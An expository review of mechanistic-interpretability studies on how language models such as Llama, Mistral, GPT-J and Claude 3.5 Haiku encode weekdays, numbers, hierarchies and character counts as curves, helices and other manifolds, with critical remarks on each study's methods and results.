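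In Llama-3.1-8B, this method's accuracy at picking the right parent ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organizations. These scores exclude relations that the model got wrong in a multiple-choice quiz. Some errors affected only one level of the hierarchy. For example, the formulas correctly placed dolphins among the cetaceans but placed cetaceans among the fish.

To test whether the model uses these vectors, the researchers subtracted the vector for the true parent from a child's activation and added the vector for another parent. The new parent became more probable than the old one in 35% to 67% of cases, depending on the domain. For example, the model reclassified Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player, but still classified LeBron James as a basketball player when the target was tennis. A formula fitted to nonsense groups would not generalize to unseen groups, so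 these results are better evidence of hierarchy than right angles are.

The researchers also varied how many dimensions of W they used when running the formula backwards. Performance was best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. The dimensions used differ between domains. A formula fitted on one domain could often identify parents in another, but interventions based on it succeeded far less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never.

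Sakata and colleagues' main conclusion is less secure: that the hierarchies have a similar structure in every domain. They compared clouds of vectors by linking points at increasing distances and tracking the clusters and loops that appeared. The difference was 0.3 to 2.5 between most pairs of domains, but about 4.3 between a domain and nouns sampled from ordinary texts. However, they had first applied the fitted formula to the domain vectors and averaged over each parent's children, and they had not processed the nouns this way. Some of the similarity between domains may therefore come from the processing. Applying the same steps to a hierarchy with shuffled parents would show how much.

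### How a sparse autoencoder can describe a curve

An SAE describes every activation as a sum of fixed directions, even if the model uses curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, ask what happens to a curve in such a description. Much like Engels and colleagues, they treat an activation as a sparse sum whose parts can have several dimensions. They call this an additive mixture of manifolds:

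x = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …

Each m is a point on one concept's manifold, such as the position of Monday on a circle or of 20 degrees on a temperature curve. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula becomes the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues use the formula to define what finding a manifold would mean, and don't claim that real networks follow it exactly.

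A manifold, like the circle of weekdays, can occupy a flat space with more dimensions than its own. One number fixes a position on a helix, but the helix occupies three dimensions. An SAE captures a manifold if it can reconstruct every point from a fixed group of dictionary vectors, with no more vectors in the group than the flat space has dimensions. For example, two vectors along the axes can produce every point on a circle of radius 1 centred on (2, 2), using coefficients between 1 and 3.

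An SAE may also cover the curve in pieces, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. In its extreme form, shattering, each vector responds to its own stretch of the curve and hardly overlaps with the others. In dilution, several vectors respond to each stretch, and these sets overlap as one moves along the curve. For the days of the week, the possibilities look like this:

| | Vectors used for the whole circle | Vectors active on Monday | How the vectors fire |
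|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 2 | Both | Together |
| Shattering | 7 or more | One or very few | Rarely together |
| Dilution | Many | Several, some shared with nearby days | Some pairs together, others apart |

All three can reconstruct the activations accurately, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which has occurred.

Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture follows if the error is small, the right k vectors exist, and no two vectors in the dictionary have a cosine above 1/(2k − 1), where k is the dimension of the flat space. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so all vectors must be at least 71 degrees apart. Dictionaries with several closely related features for the same thing break this condition. The proof also assumes an ideal search for the coefficients in place of the SAE's encoder. An ordinary SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so two perpendicular vectors could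 reach only a quarter of a circle centred on zero.

### A test with known shapes

To test SAEs on data whose true structure was known, the researchers created eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, Swiss-roll spirals, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, scaled all 48 to the same average size, and placed them at random angles in 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes, plus a little noise. They trained SAEs with 512 dictionary vectors on two million of these sums, allowing 3 to 25 vectors to be active at a time.

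The SAEs shattered the shapes and reused vectors across unrelated shapes when few vectors were active, and diluted the shapes when many were. Bhalla and colleagues report that capture was best at about four active vectors, which is hard to reconcile with their definition of capture. Each data point contains four shapes, which occupy 2.6 dimensions each on average, so capturing them fully would take about ten active vectors. Even the best-scoring SAEs may therefore fall well short of full capture.

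The benchmark is also less crowded than a real model is thought to be. Its 48 shapes together need about 126 dimensions, slightly fewer than the 128 available. The researchers define superposition as beginning only when the total needed exceeds the number available. The random subspaces still overlap, but the problem is probably harder for an SAE trained on a language model.

### Dilution in Llama

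Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using 500 million tokens of text. Each SAE learned a dictionary of about 33,000 or 66,000 vectors. They then ran prompts that varied one thing at a time, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside", and obtained curves and surfaces for days, years, ages, colours and other concepts. For each curve or surface, they added dictionary vectors one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most of what remained.

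The reconstructions kept improving well beyond the number of vectors needed for capture, so the researchers conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds. In most of the SAEs, some vectors for calendar years responded to the final digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade. The final-digit vectors may reflect how the model splits numbers into tokens, as Karkada and colleagues found with Gemma.

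Different kinds of SAE also divided the days of the week differently. One that keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients divided the space by angle, while one with the usual sparsity penalty divided it along straight lines. When Bhalla and colleagues compared the SAEs, the dictionary vectors matched poorly, but the coefficients for points on the same manifold had very similar geometry, so the shape depends less on the choice of SAE than the individual vectors do.

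### Grouping vectors by how they fire

If an SAE scatters a manifold over many vectors, researchers have to reassemble it. Counting which vectors fire together is a start, but it mixes two kinds of link. Vectors for a measured temperature and for a laboratory instrument might both fire in scientific text, though they belong to different manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues try to separate direct links from indirect ones with the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. It assigns each pattern of firing a probability:

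p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if vector i fires and −1 if it doesn't. hᵢ accounts for how often vector i fires overall, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between vectors i and j. If there are only two vectors, with both h values at zero and a coupling of 0.5, then both firing is 2.7 times as likely as only the first firing. If two vectors fire together only because each is linked to a third, the coupling between them is close to zero.

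Couplings are mostly positive for captured manifolds and mostly negative for shattered ones, so the method groups vectors with strong couplings of either sign. It then tests whether each group's reconstructed activations lie near a low-dimensional shape. On the artificial data, the groups matched the known shapes, most clearly when 8 to 16 vectors were active at a time.

The researchers compared the couplings with four other measures on Llama, using the three best vectors for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). The couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one vector fires given that another does, separated the concepts most clearly. The cosine between dictionary vectors and the correlation between their coefficients failed to separate them. The test used only nine vectors, and the researchers had chosen them using the known concepts.

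Bhalla and colleagues then applied the method to a whole SAE without specifying which concepts to look for. It recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and also found a group that tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Real SAEs exhibit dilution, which produces a mixture of positive and negative couplings, so the groups are least distinct in this case. The researchers therefore call the method a workaround.

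### What distances between SAE vectors mean

These results suggest that the distance between two dictionary vectors does not reliably measure the distance between two concepts. Two vectors that together capture the circle of weekdays can be perpendicular, just like vectors for unrelated concepts. Detectors for Monday and Thursday may point in nearly opposite directions although they belong to the same circle. Two redundant detectors for Monday may point in slightly different directions although they represent the same concept.

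Engels and colleagues searched for circles by grouping SAE vectors with high cosine similarity. This search would miss a circle that the SAE had captured with two perpendicular vectors, so the small number it found is weak evidence that circles are rare. The evidence for the circles it found is stronger, because Engels and colleagues reconstructed activations from each group instead of relying only on the angles between vectors.

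The number of vectors an SAE uses for each concept also affects the overall shape of its dictionary. If an SAE uses forty vectors for years and two for days, years count twenty times as heavily in any calculation that treats each vector as one point. The lobes that Li and colleagues reported are less affected because they depend on which vectors fire together as well as where the vectors point.

### Fitting a manifold directly

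An alternative autoencoder uses landmark points instead of directions as its dictionary and reconstructs each activation as a weighted average of nearby landmarks. This suits activations that lie on a single curve, but not activations that are sums of points from several curves. For example, if texts mention seven days and seven colours in every combination, the activations form up to 49 clusters, and a landmark in one cluster represents a specific pair of day and colour. Bhalla and colleagues proved that such landmarks cannot lie close to the manifold for days alone unless colour's contribution can be very small.

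Modell avoids dictionaries altogether with a method called the Manifold Probe. Whereas an ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as release year, the Manifold Probe also chooses the target. It looks for a function f of the year z, along with weights w and a constant b, that make this sum small:

Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ₁‖w‖² + λ₂ × (bending of f)

The last term is the integral of f's squared second derivative, which discourages functions that wiggle to fit noise. The function must also have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 with all weights at zero would be a perfect solution. Having found one function, the probe looks for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. For months on a perfect circle, the first two would be a sine and a cosine. A second regression finds the direction u in which the activations change with each function, and the estimated manifold is

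φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + f₃(z)u₃ + …

Modell applied this method to layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of songs, films and books and of US places, with half of each list held out. Some of the functions it found were easier to predict from held-out activations than the release date or the coordinates themselves. A probe fitted only to a straight timeline or map therefore misses some of the information in the activations. Modell also reports that moving activations along the fitted curve for time could make the model complete a prompt with a chosen year.

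To interpret the functions, Modell rotated them so that each was close to zero over most of its range. After the rotation, five functions of time separated the decades, and many of the 32 functions of place were each concentrated on one US state. The rotation favours localized functions, so it partly produces these neat divisions. The divisions by state would also appear if Llama-2-7B simply had a feature for each state, which is the membership objection to the original map.

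The method also assumes that a work's date is independent of everything else in its activation. On this list, songs, films and books are spread differently over the decades, so a function of the date could capture some of the difference between songs and books. Testing on held-out works doesn't reveal this problem, because they share the same imbalance.

### A benchmark for recovered shapes

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAXBENCH*, compare ten methods by what the recovered shapes do when researchers put points from them back into a model. The benchmark, from September 2026, covers six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) and four models. The researchers sample a point s from the shape and mix it into the activation h while the model answers an unrelated prompt:

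h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

Another language model then gives the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it mentions the concept, reads fluently and follows the original instruction. A fourth rating, for diversity, is high if the outputs cover many examples of the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, so any very low rating pulls it down.

For the days of the week, some of the scores were:

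| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Single direction (difference of averages) | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Best-matching SAE vectors | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Flat subspace around the concept's average | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

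Flat subspaces and curves did much better than single directions. For days, the full curve was clearly best only in Gemma-3-27B, although Appapogu and colleagues describe it as the best method overall apart from prompting. In Llama-3.1-8B it scored below the flat subspace, and in Qwen-3.5-4B the two were practically tied. On this test, therefore, knowing that days form a curve adds little to knowing which flat subspace they roughly lie in.

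Another comparison supports the same conclusion. The flat subspaces in the table are affine, meaning that they pass through the average of the concept's activations instead of through zero. Forcing them through zero lowered their scores in all four models. Appapogu and colleagues also sampled points in random directions around the average, without using any recovered shape. In Gemma-3-1B, these points scored 1.39 over the six concepts, compared with 1.54 to 1.59 for the five affine methods and 0.99 for the SAE vectors. Random directions did much worse in the other three models, so the recovered directions contributed more there.

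The researchers set the offset for the SAE vectors to zero, so these vectors had no such average to start from. That choice, rather than the vectors themselves, may explain part of their low score.

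## Whether models compute with these shapes

GPT-2 places the days of the week in order on a circle, which seems suited to arithmetic with days, but it can't do that arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave it 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of a day and a number from one to seven. It got 8 right, one more than it would have by naming the same day every time.

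A probe can also read the day from a coordinate that no later layer uses, and only an intervention would reveal that. Researchers delete part of an activation, usually by setting it to zero or its average, to test whether the model needs it. To test whether that part is enough to determine the answer, they replace it with a version that represents something else and check whether the answer changes to match.

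Replacing a whole activation shows only that the information is somewhere in it. To test whether a model computes with a shape, researchers have to change the activation's position on the shape and prevent the rest of the activation from supplying the answer.

### Moving a day round its circle

Engels and colleagues did this with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. Llama answered 29 and 143 correctly. But neither model could do the same sums in mathematical notation, such as 5 + 3 (mod 7).

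The researchers worked on the activation at the token for the day. They reduced it to its five largest principal components and fitted a linear probe that maps each day to its ideal point on a circle. To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced the activation with

x* = x̄ + B(c − c̄)

Here x̄ is the average activation over all the prompts, c̄ is the position of that average in the circle's plane, and c is Thursday's ideal point. The matrix B converts a position in the plane back into an activation. Thursday's place on the circle is therefore the only information in the new activation that distinguishes one day from another. If the model uses the circle, it should now complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday".

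They compared moving the point on the circle with three other changes: replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, replacing only its five largest components, and setting it to the average. They measured how much each change raised the score of the new answer relative to the original one. In the early layers of both models, moving the point had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation, especially for weekdays. The effect dropped at layers 15 to 17, where attention copies the day to the last token of the prompt. After that, changes at the day's own token come too late to affect the answer.

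The circle also usually did better than the five components, but the comparison was biased in the circle's favour. When Engels and colleagues replaced the five components, they left the rest of the activation unchanged, so traces of the original day could still influence the answer. In the circle test, they removed those traces by averaging.

They also moved the point to positions that no real day occupies, at many angles and distances from the centre. Mistral 7B's answers suggested that the angle encodes the day.

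The circle they had found with an SAE in layer 8 of Mistral 7B worked too. Moving a point on it put the new answer's logarithmic score ahead of the old one's by 2.01 on average, or odds of about 7 to 1. A circle from a probe fitted directly to layer 8 gave 2.58, or about 13 to 1. But when the same circles were used in layer 6, the SAE's still gave 2.32 and the probe's had no effect. The researchers take this as a sign that the SAE had found a more genuine feature.

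These experiments show that a position in a plane is enough to specify which day the prompt is about, but not how the model gets from Monday to Wednesday. It could rotate the point by two-sevenths of a turn, or use the point only to identify Monday and do the addition elsewhere.

### Numbers on a helix

Evidence suggests that models add ordinary numbers by something like rotation. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. After GPT-J's first layer, the activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 contained strong patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers below 100, the first principal component also rose roughly linearly with the number.

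A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix, the shape of a corkscrew. Kantamneni and Tegmark generalized this to several circles that share one line:

activation(a) ≈ C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C places these nine quantities in activation space. The researchers chose the period of 100 partly because people count in tens.

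A number's position on each circle is its remainder when divided by the circle's period. The number 17, for example, is at position 1 on the circle of period 2, 2 on the circle of period 5, and 7 on the circle of period 10. Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 7 is at 252 degrees and 6 is at 216. Their sum is 468 degrees, a full turn plus 108 degrees, which is the position of 3, the last digit of 13. The other circles determine the rest of the answer in the same way. Researchers call this method the Clock algorithm.

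To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a prompt with the wrong first number, then replaced the activation at that number with a reconstruction of the activation for the right number. They compared reconstructions from the helix, principal components and a polynomial, all three with nine terms. The table shows how much each method raised the score of the correct answer in GPT-J at that method's best layer.

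| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles without the line | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x, if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

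For addition, the helix recovered 86% of the effect of the whole activation, and most of that came from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula isn't so flexible that it can fit any data. Deleting the helix from the activation harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. But for multiplication, division and the simple equation, the principal components did better than the helix, so GPT-J's representation of numbers must contain something else that it uses for these tasks.

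When GPT-J adds two numbers, a small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices of both numbers to the last token. In layers 14 to 18, the parts of the model that process each token separately combine these into a helix for the sum, which later layers convert into the answer. At some layers, replacing the last token's activation with a nine-term helix for the sum worked better than replacing it with 27 principal components.

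Finding a helix for the inputs and another for the answer doesn't fully show how a model gets from one to the other. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on addition with wrap-around and found that minor changes to the set-up could lead a network to learn a different algorithm from the same data. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite a rival account, in which language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in separate neurons.

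### From August to 8 and back

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. If a model has circles for adding numbers, it can use them for such questions and doesn't need to rotate the circle of weekdays or months.

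They first looked for the layer where the addition happens. For each task, they searched the last token's activation for a few directions whose contents they could swap between prompts with predictable results. For example, moving only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. Just before the second half of layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time for both the starting point and the number of steps. Just after it, swaps of the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but swaps of the final answer worked almost every time. The same change occurred at the same point for weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and plain sums, although the two inputs were somewhat blurred together in plain sums.

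Probes found the circle of months or days throughout the layers at the token for the month or day, but couldn't reliably find it at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs. A rotation would require the circle to be at the last token by the time the inputs are combined. The probes covered only the five largest principal components, so they could have missed a circle in the smaller ones.

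Swapping between tasks gives stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues moved the contents of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, the swap worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly, and it worked at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar and clock tasks. Conversely, moving "six months after August" into a plain sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. These swaps gave the predicted number over 60% of the time. Sums of 3 and 15 both stand for March, but they produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced them to a position on a circle of twelve.

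The method also locates some of the model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. When the researchers moved these failed questions into plain sums, the model gave the correct total (30 for this example) in 63% of cases. It had often done the addition correctly and then failed to convert the result into a month.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition in layer 18 to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. They selected these neurons by how strongly each one's output pointed into the directions that carry the answer to plain sums. Nearly all the neurons that met the same standard for weekdays, months or hours were among these 28.

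The neurons fall into groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron in the group for period 5 fires in a pattern that repeats every five numbers and pushes the activation round the circle of period 5. This is where the trigonometry becomes visible. The standard formula for adding two angles is

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

which requires multiplication, and each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B multiplies two weighted sums of its input. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one of these sums mainly tracks the starting point and the other mainly tracks the number of steps, at least for the question about hours. The researchers suggest that this division lets the model combine the two.

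They then altered the neurons and measured accuracy:

| Task | Unaltered | All other layer-18 neurons set to zero | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1–7 days ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months, 1–12 months ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours, 1–24 hours ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
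| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of layer 18's contribution to these tasks. Without them, the model still names the right weekday 41% of the time, nearly three times the chance rate, so it must have other ways to find some answers.

Removing just the two neurons for odd and even numbers shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours. This suggests why the model has small circles even though a circle of period 100 could in principle distinguish all these sums. The numbers 13, 14 and 15 are close together on the large circle, and knowing that the answer is even rules out 13 and 15.

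The researchers also changed the circles directly. They fitted probes for each period on plain sums, then used them to set the total in a calendar question to a number they chose. On average, the model's answers changed to match, so a total of 6 led to June. However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the method largely failed for some prompts, such as "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the company that employs several of the researchers, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

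### Whether the two findings conflict

The measurements are compatible because they concern different steps. Engels and colleagues changed the day at its own token, before attention had copied it to the end of the prompt. Feucht and colleagues found the circle at that token too. The addition happens later, at the last token. A model would produce both sets of results if it identified August from its place on a circle, converted it to 8, added 6 and converted 14 back to a month.

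Results from Llama-3.1-8B change the interpretation of the circles that Engels and colleagues call "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. The circle of weekdays seems to specify the input, and something like it reappears with the output, but the model does the addition with circles whose periods are based on 10, not 7 or 12. This also fits with both Llama models failing at explicit sums such as 5 + 3 (mod 7), since neither has a general method for modular arithmetic to reuse.

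The reconciliation is best supported for Llama. Feucht and colleagues did not test Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues got their most detailed results, and they caution that the mechanism may not exist in other models. They also studied only questions that count forwards and didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February. That conversion has to discard multiples of 12, so it could still use the circle of months.

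### How Claude decides when to break a line

The clearest case of a model computing with a curve comes from predicting line breaks in text of limited width, which is common in emails, source code and court rulings. To predict a break, a model has to know how many characters the line already contains, how many are allowed, and whether the next word will fit, but it receives only tokens, which vary in length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

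The model first counts the characters in the line so far. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted this count with an R² of 0.985. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of its variation in six dimensions. Ten features from a dictionary similar to an SAE's cover the curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters. The output of each attention head in the first layer lies close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added.

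The model then compares the count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores at the line breaks. Attention heads are suited to this because they work by comparison. A head computes one vector from the current token and one from each earlier token, and copies most from the earlier tokens where the dot product of the two vectors is largest. If count and width were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them. With a width of 50, a count of 42 would give 2,100 and a count of 60 would give 3,000. The product keeps growing past the end of the line, so it can't mark the point where the line is nearly full.

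On a curve, the dot product can have a peak. In a simplified version, suppose both quantities lie on a circle, at two degrees per character. A width of 50 is at 100 degrees. If a head rotates the count forward by 10 degrees before comparing them, the dot product is the cosine of the angle that remains:

| Characters so far | Angle after rotation | Difference from the width | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
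| 20 | 50° | 50° | 0.64 |
| 45 | 100° | 0° | 1 |
| 70 | 150° | 50° | 0.64 |

The head responds most strongly when five characters remain, and the same rotation works for any width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that do much the same thing to the real curves. Before a head's weights act, the vectors for counts and widths are poorly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, each count is almost perfectly aligned with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this alignment. Several heads rotate the curve by different amounts, because one head's output is ambiguous. For example, the first head they describe responds about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters. The sum of the heads' outputs traces a smooth curve with a distinct place for each number of remaining characters.

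Finally, the model has to compare the space left with the length of the next word it predicts. Late in the model, these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions. If they are the two axes of a graph, a diagonal line separates the cases where the word fits from the cases where it doesn't. This boundary is flat, so a later layer can detect it in one step. On real text, a boundary that the researchers computed from average activations had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91% of the time it scored a place that needed a line break above one that didn't.

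### Changing the count

When the researchers removed the character-count directions from an early layer, the model's predictions became much worse at line breaks and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing the directions for the number of characters remaining had the same effect.

They also changed the count itself. One prompt ended 42 characters into a line that was too short for the next word, "aluminum". They replaced the activation a with

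a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ is the average activation at a count of 42 and μ_c is the average at another count c. Doing this at the last two tokens in three early layers changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions of the curve. Changing the number of characters remaining had a similar effect. The researchers also found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting heads and make the model misjudge the line, which they compare to visual illusions.

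These interventions, like those on weekdays, show that the model uses the information in a particular subspace. The evidence for the curve itself comes from the attention heads, whose weights perform a rotation that wouldn't be possible in one dimension, and this makes the case stronger than the one for weekdays. This analysis took a lot of work, and Gurnee and colleagues say it was feasible because they knew in advance what the curve might represent. They expect the approach to be harder for concepts that don't correspond to a number.

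Part of the result also holds in Llama-3.1-8B, a model that anyone can inspect. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix-like curve for the character count in layer 5. Deleting the curve's three main dimensions sharply increased the error in placing line breaks, while deleting three random dimensions didn't.

### Training a model on the shape

Todd and colleagues then turned the question round. If a model computes with a shape, making the shape more regular might improve its answers. They trained a small set of additional weights for Llama-3.1-8B without ever telling it whether its answers were right. The training only moved its activations closer to an ideal arrangement, by minimising

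loss = average of ‖m̂ᵥ − mᵥ‖² / r² + λ(s/s₀ − τ)²

For each value v, such as a starting month of June, m̂ᵥ is the average position of the prompts with that value and mᵥ is the ideal position. The constant r² adjusts for the original spread of the averages. The second term controls how widely prompts with the same value scatter. In this term, s is the current scatter, s₀ is the original scatter and τ is the desired ratio.

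For questions about months, the ideal positions were evenly spaced points on the number circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 in layer 18. For line breaks, they were points on a regular helix in layer 5. The researchers compared this with ordinary training on the correct outputs:

| Task and measure | Original model | Trained on outputs | Trained on geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months, share correct | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
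| Line breaks, average error in characters | 13.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 |

Training on geometry did as well as ordinary training on month arithmetic and achieved about two-thirds of its improvement on line breaks. For month arithmetic, both methods trained only on sums up to 24, but the test included sums up to 96. The geometric training did get some information from labels, since the ideal positions encode that June is 6. The researchers took those positions from earlier work on how the model adds.

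A further test by Todd and colleagues suggests that the neater circles did not cause the improvement. When they copied only the neater circles from the trained model into the original one, accuracy on months rose from 36.3% to 37.3%, no more than when they copied random directions. Copying the neater helix reduced the line-break error only from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. For months, they recovered most of the gain by copying the 16 directions that training had changed the most.

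Training towards the right shape must therefore have changed other parts of the activations too, and those changes produced most of the improvement. Ordinary training on line breaks supports this conclusion, since it gave the lowest error but barely made the helix more regular. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the original model, 73% after ordinary training and 93% after geometric training. Todd and colleagues call their results a "functional validation" of the earlier accounts of both mechanisms. The results show that these places in the model are useful targets for training, but they give little evidence that irregular shapes caused its errors.

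### Ordered years and date questions

In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested models in five languages on 15,000 questions about dates, time zones and the order of events. They also fitted linear probes for the year, month and day to the models' activations. They used the probes' R², which they call temporal linearity, to measure how well each model orders time.

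Models with a higher R² tended to answer more questions correctly in English (correlation 0.77) and Chinese (0.75). The correlation was weaker in German (0.44) and Arabic (0.34) and almost absent in Hausa (0.10). In Arabic and Hausa, accuracy depended more on how badly the tokenizer broke up the dates. A regression on 285,000 individual answers, which controlled for question difficulty and general model ability, showed the same contrast between languages with more training text and those with less.

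Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that this is a correlation. A model that has seen more text about dates could have better-ordered activations and give better answers without using that order to produce the answers. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that strong models place years along an internal axis that supports arithmetic, but a high R² doesn't require a straight axis, as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. To test the suggestion, researchers would have to change the order of the years inside a model and see whether its date arithmetic changed too.

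## Whether points between concepts mean anything

A circle of weekdays is a smooth curve that researchers draw through seven observed points, so it also passes through positions between Monday and Tuesday. Those positions might represent a time late Monday night, or uncertainty about which of the two days is right. They might also mean nothing, if the model uses only the seven points.

Averaging any two activations gives a midpoint, so the existence of a point between two concepts does not show that it means anything. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a midpoint between the smell of rain and type inference, a technique in programming languages. It treats an in-between state as relevant if it lies in a stable region, takes part in later computation, changes the output systematically or responds consistently to interventions. Tests of these properties for points between weekdays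 have produced conflicting results.

### Early Monday and late Monday

The weekday circles that Engels and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders had no points between the days. To test whether Mistral 7B could produce such points, they gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". They projected the layer 30 activations onto the top two principal components of the activations for the ordinary weekdays. The early version of each day lay closer to the day before, and the late version closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

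Their definition of a multi-dimensional feature doesn't require continuity, though they note that points between the days would lower the mixture index and make the circle look more like a genuine representation of time. But the plot doesn't compare these shifts with the effect of words unrelated to time, or show whether the model uses the shifts.

Their interventions at positions between days also don't show whether those positions mean anything. The researchers recorded which day got the highest score at each position, but one of the days would get the highest score even if the position meant nothing.

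### Matching curves in activations and answers

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for continuity in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and took the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32. They averaged the activations for questions with the same answer, then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes exactly through the averages.

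They fitted a second curve to the model's answers. Each answer is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words together. The distance between two lists p and q is

d(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists that don't overlap. The answers formed a ring too, because the model gives some probability to neighbouring days. For example, Goodfire's *manifold steering*, a plain-language account of the work, notes that when the answer is Monday, Sunday and Tuesday are more probable than Thursday.

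Wurgaft and colleagues then compared distances along the two curves. They also steered activations from one value to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and measured how far the resulting answers strayed from the answer curve:

| Concept | Correlation of distances, both along curves | Same, with straight lines between activations | Straying when steered along the curve | Straying when steered in a straight line |
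|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Steering along a straight path made probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more probable than any single day.

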